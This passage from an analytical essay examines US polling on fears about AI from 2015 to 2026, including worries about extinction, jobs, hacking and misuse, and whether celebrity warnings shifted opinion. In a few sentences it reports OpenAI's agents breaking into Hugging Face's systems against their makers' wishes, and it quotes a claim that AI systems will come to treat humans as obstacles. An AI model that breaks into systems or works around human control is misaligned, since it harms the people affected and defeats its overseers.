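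The United States has about 260 million adults. The audiences below are assumptions, not sales or viewing figures. The first change per person is the Harvard result for people who had heard a little about the subject, the second is the Harvard result for the whole matched audience, and the third is a guess.

| Assumed audience | Assumed change per person | Change in the national mean |
|---|---|---|
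| 100,000 people read the book | 12 points | 0.005 points |
| 10 million watch an interview | 6 points | 0.23 points |
| 50 million see a headline | 1 point | 0.19 points |

The viewers move the national mean about fifty times as much as the readers do, although each viewer changes half as much. The two effects would be equal if each viewer moved by only 0.12 points. The figure for readers is also probably too high, because MIRI's campaign relied on preorders from people who already knew the argument. If four in five readers moved by only 3 points, like the Harvard listeners who had already heard a great deal, the book's direct effect on the national mean would fall to about 0.002 points.

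A book about AI can therefore hardly change national opinion through its readers alone. It has to reach the public through the interviews, reviews and headlines it leads to. The public's beliefs depend more on what this coverage leaves out, such as the condition in the 2025 book's title, than on the book's contents.

The national mean also leaves out some things that campaigners care about. It counts a senator's opinion the same as anyone else's, although persuading one senator may do more for a treaty than making a million viewers slightly more worried. Many of the interviews also would not have happened without the book.

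Some AI safety groups have partnered with influencers such as Hank Green, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which also described an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley that required members to devote 60 percent of their content to AI's effects on society, from automation at work to catastrophe. Research on advertising gives this approach some support. *Do Influencers Influence?*, by Lee, Walter and colleagues, combined 39 experiments and found no significant difference between social media influencers and traditional celebrities. In a pilot study of 100 participants described in *Effective AI Outreach*, brief explainers raised concern about AI and support for regulating it, though the pilot's author was also calling for a mass movement on AI safety.

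The effect of even a successful campaign on this scale would be almost impossible to detect in ordinary polls. If people's estimates of the risk have a standard deviation of 30 points, a pollster would have to question about 130,000 people before the campaign and another 130,000 afterward to have an even chance of telling a rise of 0.23 points from sampling error.

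## Which AI futures the public has feared, 2015–2026

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans were telling pollsters they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But more of them saw a high risk of hacking, job losses, and people becoming unable to make decisions without a machine than saw a high risk of extinction. When pollsters let them name any national problem, they most often named the economy and the government. Worry about extinction has grown since 2015, but the polls give only limited evidence that celebrity warnings caused the increase.

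### Questions that pollsters repeated

The longest polling record on fear of human extinction from AI comes from Monmouth University in New Jersey. In the spring of 2015, Monmouth asked 1,005 American adults by telephone how worried they were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race." Sixteen percent were very worried and 28 percent somewhat worried. When Monmouth asked 805 adults the same question in January 2023, 25 percent were very worried and 30 percent somewhat worried (Monmouth University Poll, 2023). The total had risen 11 points, from 44 to 55 percent. The samples were small, but chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than about eight points.

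In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth." Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27 percent were somewhat concerned. YouGov later repeated the question. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that by September 2026 concern had jumped among liberals and had not changed among conservatives.

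The other repeated questions are about AI in general. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) tracks feelings about AI in daily life since 2021. Birnbaum's *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (2026) reports Quinnipiac University's March 2026 results, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the September results. Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos have asked about AI's effect on society since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

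All of the results in this table come from American adults:

| Pollster | Answer | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth | Worried that AI could threaten the human race's existence | 44 percent, April 2015 | 55 percent, January 2023 |
| YouGov | Concerned that AI will end the human race (liberals) | 42 percent, 2023 | 61 percent, September 2026 |
| YouGov | The same (conservatives) | 45 percent, 2023 | 44 percent, September 2026 |
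| Pew | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37 percent, 2021 | 52 percent, June 2026 |
| Pew | AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64 percent, 2024 | 71 percent, June 2026 |
| Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44 percent, April 2025 | 55 percent, March 2026; 53 percent, September 2026 |
| Reuters/Ipsos | AI has a negative impact on society | 36 percent, August 2026 | 39 percent, September 2026 |

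Pew's June 2026 survey had 3,488 respondents, Quinnipiac's March survey 1,397, and the September poll by Reuters and Ipsos 1,277.

### Questions asked once

Many of the best-known poll results come from questions that nobody has repeated in the same words. They show what people will agree to, but not how opinion has changed over time.

The British Science Association commissioned one of the earliest polls on public fears about AI in 2016. In June 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked Americans what effect on humanity they expected from "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant work better than people. Palmer (2019) reported a HarrisX poll of registered voters. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules on AI, asked voters about the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had published in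 May.

YouGov ran a survey for Yahoo News in October 2025, the month of FLI's statement. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog essay, gives the main results. Three more American polls came out in autumn 2026. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) summarizes one that Politico commissioned from the London firm Public First. Quinnipiac asked about human survival in its September poll. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) presents the third, by ABC, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos.

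| Date | Country and sample | What respondents accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Britain, about 2,000 adults | AI threatens humanity's long-term survival | 36 percent |
| June 2018 | US, 2,000 adults | High-level machine intelligence would be "extremely bad", possibly causing extinction | 12 percent |
| April 2019 | US, 1,004 registered voters | AI is a "threat to the human race" | 57 percent |
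| July 2023 | US, 1,001 voters | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | 70 percent |
| October 2025 | US, 1,770 adults | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53 percent |
| 13–15 September 2026 | US, 2,064 adults | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63 percent |
| September 2026 | US, adults nationwide | They are somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73 percent |
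| October 2026 | US, adults nationwide | There is a "high risk" of human extinction from AI's growth | 33 percent |

The shares range from 12 to 73 percent, probably in large part because the questions were worded differently. Respondents to Zhang and Dafoe's survey had to choose the outcome they expected on a scale from extremely good to extremely bad. Someone who thought a good outcome likely and extinction merely possible would not have chosen "extremely bad". Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were about something that might happen, and it is much easier to be concerned about an outcome than to expect it.

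The last two rows are compatible, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent, as Irene did in November, could be very concerned and still not call the risk high. Similarly, 63 percent of American respondents in the Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk, but only 37 percent called the risk significant or called humanity's destruction almost certain. That is close to the 33 percent in the ABC poll who saw a high risk.

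Ignoring these differences can make separate polls look like a trend that nobody has measured. SmarterArticles cites the 53 percent of October 2025 and the 63 percent of September 2026, and concludes that the warnings of that September raised the figure. But calling a disaster "likely" is a stronger claim than calling it a "moderate risk". A person who saw a 20 percent chance of disaster on both occasions could have answered "not likely" to YouGov and "moderate" to Public First.

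The 70 percent figure from July 2023 instead measures voters' support for making the risk a priority. It is probably so high partly because the question included no tradeoff.

### Extinction beside the other dangers

The October 2026 ABC poll allows the best comparison, because the same people rated several dangers on the same scale.

| Possible result of AI's growth | Share who see a "high risk" |
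|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73 percent |
| Many jobs disappear | 65 percent |
| People can no longer make their own decisions without AI | 62 percent |
| Economic inequality increases | 54 percent |
| Humans become extinct | 33 percent |

Extinction came last by 21 points. This spread is more informative than the results of FLI's 2025 poll, in which respondents accepted all six listed risks at almost the same rate. Still, a third of adults is a large group, about the same share as the 34 percent who saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier. People who thought extinction less likely than hacking may also have dreaded it more, since they were rating how high each risk was, not how terrible the result would be.

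Even among possible causes of human extinction, AI has not been the most widely feared. In April 2023, soon after the pause letter and Yudkowsky's *TIME* article appeared, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes worried more Americans than AI did.

#### Loss of control, or misuse by people

In the Yahoo survey, 63 percent of respondents thought AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control, while 53 percent thought it was likely to destroy humanity. Some respondents therefore expected people to lose control of AI but survive. That outcome is consistent with the fourth step of the catastrophe argument but not with the title of the 2025 book.

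But people worry more about humans using AI to cause harm than about AI acting on its own. In a Quinnipiac University Poll, 52 percent were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews with 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found that most Americans worried about AI acting on its own to harm people, and that an even larger share worried about people using it to harm others. Misuse was already a common concern before the recent chatbots. In a 2022 survey for the research organization MITRE, listed by AI Impacts, 78 percent were concerned about malicious use.

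These answers differ in emphasis from most of the famous warnings. Hawking, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares mainly feared a machine that nobody controls. The public's leading fear is closer to FLI's July 2015 letter about weapons, or to Gates's later remark about a few people controlling an extremely intelligent platform.

#### Jobs

Large majorities of Americans feared for jobs before ChatGPT was released and still do. Monmouth found that 72 percent in 2015 and 73 percent in 2023 thought that machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy. In March 2026 Quinnipiac found that 70 percent expected AI to reduce job opportunities, 14 points more than a year earlier.

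Young adults' views on AI and jobs have changed fastest. In Pew Research Center's surveys, the share of Americans under 30 who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2026. In 2021, job loss was already one of the main reasons people gave Pew for their concern about AI.

#### Fakes, surveillance and weapons

Pollsters have asked about deception less directly. In January 2023, the Monmouth University Poll found that 78 percent of Americans thought it would be bad if AI wrote news articles, and 65 percent thought students were very likely to cheat with programs such as ChatGPT. These answers measure disapproval of a use of AI rather than fear of a future in which fakes are widespread.

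Attitudes to surveillance depend on who is watching and why. In the same Monmouth poll, 54 percent thought it was a good idea to use facial recognition to monitor people entering places such as stadiums. Support was 71 percent among people who had heard nothing about recent AI developments and 45 percent among those who had heard a lot. Americans are less relaxed about their own data. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that majorities expect AI to put their personal information at risk. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked people to rate the importance of 13 problems that governments and companies would have to manage, and surveillance, fake content, cyberattacks and data privacy were among the highest rated.

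Opposition to AI weapons has increased. The share of Americans who called it a bad idea to let armed drones choose which buildings to attack rose from 54 percent in 2015 to 63 percent in 2023. In March 2026, after reports that the Pentagon had used Anthropic's technology in operations in Venezuela and Iran, a slight majority told Quinnipiac they opposed letting AI select military targets, and 36 percent supported it.

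No poll described here measured all these dangers on the same scale, so any full ranking is approximate. Hacking and job loss are near the top, and extinction is well below them.

### What people name without a prompt

All of these questions mentioned AI, so the answers can't measure salience. Only open questions can do that.

Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. In August 2026 the economy and the government dominated the answers, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026). About a month earlier, news had come out that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, but even this real incident had not made AI a leading concern. Semafor's *Economic worries top list of world’s concerns, report finds* (2026) reports a similar order abroad. Across 107 countries in 2025, a median of 23 percent named the economy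 and 10 percent named work. Some of those who named work may have had AI in mind.

This question may understate fear of extinction, because a person asked about her country's biggest problem today may not think of something that could happen to the whole species in twenty years. Answers can also change quickly after a disaster. Forty-six percent of Americans named terrorism in the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but fewer than 1 percent did in August 2026. AI had not caused a comparable disaster by then.

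SmarterArticles uses another Gallup survey to argue that Americans don't really worry about AI. In March 2026, Gallup asked how much people worried about 16 national problems, and healthcare came first. AI was not on the list, so the survey can't show how much people worried about it.

Extinction still isn't the most common answer when an open question mentions AI but no particular danger. In June 2025 Pew asked people who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words. They most often said that AI would weaken human skills and relationships. In the ABC poll, 62 percent saw a high risk of people losing the ability to decide for themselves, which suggests that this fear is widespread. It resembles the gradual dependence on machines that Bill Joy described in 2000 more than anything Hawking or Musk talked about.

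*Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), Pew Research Center's latest survey of economic worries, found that half of 5,062 adults were very concerned about AI's role in the economy in the week ending 4 October. More were very concerned about energy (74 percent), food and consumer goods (73 percent), healthcare (69 percent) and housing (66 percent). About as many (48 percent) were very concerned about people being unable to find work.

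#### The stories people already know

People may agree that AI could end humanity because an argument persuaded them or because they recognize the story. In *Scary Robots* (2019), Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal showed 1,078 people in Britain eight common stories about AI, four hopeful and four frightening. In the frightening ones, AI rises up and takes power over people, makes them obsolete, makes them lose their humanity, or becomes better company than other people.

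Of the eight stories, only the two in which AI makes life easier or longer excited people more than they worried them. Even hopeful stories about AI can therefore cause anxiety, and an uprising is only one of several frightening futures people can imagine. The Skynet answers from Obozintsev's students show how strong the image of an uprising can be. If a poll's only question is whether AI might destroy humanity, its results can't distinguish people who have followed Bostrom's reasoning from people who have seen *The Terminator*.

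#### From worry to action

Far more people support action on AI than believe extinction is a high risk. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86 percent of Americans would make AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Asked about pace, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News found that very few wanted AI stopped completely, partly because most thought the United States had to stay ahead of China. People apparently find a temporary stop more reasonable than a permanent one.

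Few people have protested against AI. SmarterArticles reports that about 300 people marched past AI companies' offices in London in February 2026, in what the organizers called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. The essay contrasts this with the 53 percent of Americans who thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. The comparison is a little unfair because it compares British marchers with American survey respondents, but the gap is so large that the conclusion probably holds. Most people who accept the danger don't act as though it were their most urgent problem, and they may also doubt that marching would help.

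### Were the warnings the cause?

Each wave of warnings came close to other events that could have frightened people. The polls on either side show how hard it is to separate them:

| When | What happened | Nearest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2015 | Musk, Hawking and Gates warn; FLI publishes two letters | 44 percent worried about extinction in April 2015, with no earlier answer to the same question |
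| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 55 percent worried in January 2023 |
| March–May 2023 | Pause letter, *TIME* article, Hinton's departure, CAIS statement | Concern about AI among over-30s rose mainly between 2021 and 2023 |
| 2023–2026 | Chatbots become part of everyday life | Share of adults who use ChatGPT rose from 18 to 44 percent |
| September–October 2025 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and FLI's statement | "More harm than good" rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026 |
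| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | "More harm than good" at 53 percent in September |
| September 2026 | Coxon's resignation post and company heads' calls to slow down | "Negative impact" rose from 36 to 39 percent between August and 20 September |

#### The first wave

Monmouth's first poll, in 2015, came too late to measure the effect of the earliest warnings, because Musk, Hawking and Gates had already given theirs. But Cambridge Reports had asked Americans a similar question to one of Monmouth's in 1987, when it asked whether AI would do society more good or more harm. The share who expected more harm changed little, from 39 percent in 1987 to 42 percent in 2015 and 41 percent in 2023, while the share who expected more good fell from 20 to 11 and then to 9 percent.

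The best sign that the warnings affected public fears is which fears grew between 2015 and 2023. Worry about human existence rose by 11 points and opposition to attack drones by 9, while fears about jobs and views on AI's overall balance of harm and good hardly changed. Musk, Hawking and FLI had publicized two dangers in 2014 and 2015, extinction and autonomous weapons. If people had simply become more hostile to AI, their answers about jobs and society should have worsened too. But fear about jobs was already so high that it had less room to grow, and the war in Ukraine had put armed drones in the news by 2023.

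Another result counts against the warnings. In both years, people who had heard a lot about recent AI developments were about as worried about extinction as people who had heard little or nothing. Age points the same way. Among adults under 35, the share who had heard a lot nearly quadrupled, from 12 to 45 percent, yet worry rose by only about 4 points, compared with 12 among older adults. If news of the warnings had spread the fear, the young should have changed most. (Each age group was small, so these differences are uncertain.)

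News coverage may have raised worry among people who followed AI closely, even though they were only about as worried as everyone else. In 2015 college graduates followed AI more closely than other people and were much less worried, at 28 percent compared with 54 percent of those with a high school education or less. If the news had no effect, people who followed AI closely should therefore have been less worried than average, and they weren't. Monmouth's figures are compatible with this explanation but don't establish it.

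#### ChatGPT and everyday use

Monmouth repeated its question two months after ChatGPT's release, when 60 percent of respondents had heard of the chatbot or similar products. The rise in worry could have come from ChatGPT, from eight years of warnings, or from both. It can't have come from the pause letter or the CAIS statement, which appeared later.

General concern about AI among Americans aged 30 and over rose mostly between 2021 and 2023, according to Pew Research Center. ChatGPT's release and the warnings of spring 2023 both fell in that period. This group's concern changed much less between 2023 and June 2026, even though the share of all adults who used ChatGPT more than doubled and the 2025 campaigns took place.

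Familiarity with chatbots doesn't seem to have calmed people much or alarmed them. In February 2026, about half of American adults told Pew Research Center that they used chatbots, up from a third in 2024, yet more adults expected AI to harm society than to benefit it. In the Yahoo survey, 85 percent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, which is compatible with distrusting what their makers will build next.

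#### The book and the statement of 2025

The share of Quinnipiac respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose by 11 points in the year that included Yudkowsky and Soares's book and FLI's statement. The timing suggests the book may have contributed, but people had many reasons to view AI less favorably that had nothing to do with extinction. The share expecting fewer job opportunities rose even more, and 65 percent of respondents opposed a data center in their own community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise.

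Politics makes the campaigns' effect harder to judge. FLI and MIRI had both sought conservative endorsers, and Steve Bannon backed the book and the statement. But YouGov, which asked the same question repeatedly, found that concern had risen since 2023 only among liberals. Bannon may have kept conservatives' concern from falling as the Trump administration embraced the AI industry, but he didn't visibly increase it.

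Other polls show a smaller or different partisan divide. In the ABC poll, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. In the Politico poll, 72 percent of voters on the left and 61 percent on the right saw at least a moderate risk, and 17 percent of each group thought humanity's destruction was almost certain. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. A new technology that everyone has seen should have alarmed both sides to some degree, so party loyalty probably affects which warnings people believe.

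#### Jacob Coxon's post

The most widely seen warning came from Jacob Coxon, a little-known 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, and wrote that AI's own developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance above 10 percent within ten years.

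The *Los Angeles Times* article "Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?" (2026) put the post's views at more than 150 million. That figure counts views rather than individual people, and many of the viewers were probably outside the United States, but the post must still have reached vastly more people than any of the books. Yudkowsky proposed that future generations celebrate the date as "Coxon Day".

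Coxon had inside knowledge rather than fame, and he had given up his job, which made his sincerity hard to question. In these respects he resembled Hinton in 2023 more than Musk in 2014. Hubinger's reply meant that a current employee was on record too. Coxon's post appeared less than two months after the public learned of the Hugging Face break-in, so readers already had a real example of AI agents acting against their makers' wishes.

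The polls that followed can't isolate the effect of the post, because within five days Dario Amodei had called for slower AI development, Sam Altman and Musk had backed him, and President Trump had dismissed the danger. By 20 September, 69 percent of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society had risen by three points since August, which is within the polls' likely sampling error. If the rise was real and came entirely from those who had followed the news, about one in 23 of them, on net, had changed their minds.

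In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who saw AI as harmful in daily life did not rise between March and late September, a period that includes both the break-in and the post. This is good evidence that the summer's events did not make Americans more pessimistic about AI in general, though they may have made people more afraid of extinction. Quinnipiac found that 73 percent were concerned about human survival, but it has no earlier result to show whether that concern had grown.

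People outside the United States shared the concern. Public First asked the Politico questions in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, interviewing more than 2,000 people in each country. Between 55 and 65 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Between 22 and 33 percent thought the risk was very low or nonexistent. American politics alone can't explain such similar results. Possible explanations include the spread of the technology, worldwide coverage of the September warnings, and films that people in all six countries have watched for decades.

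Coverage of Coxon also presents the old images alongside the argument, which the 2014 stories about Musk's demon rarely included. The *Los Angeles Times* columnist Anita Chabria introduced the danger with *The Matrix*, *Terminator* and *WarGames*, then quoted MIRI's Rob Bensinger. He said that AI systems grow more relentless at getting around obstacles, and that "eventually humans will be obstacles" unless people give the systems exactly the right goals.
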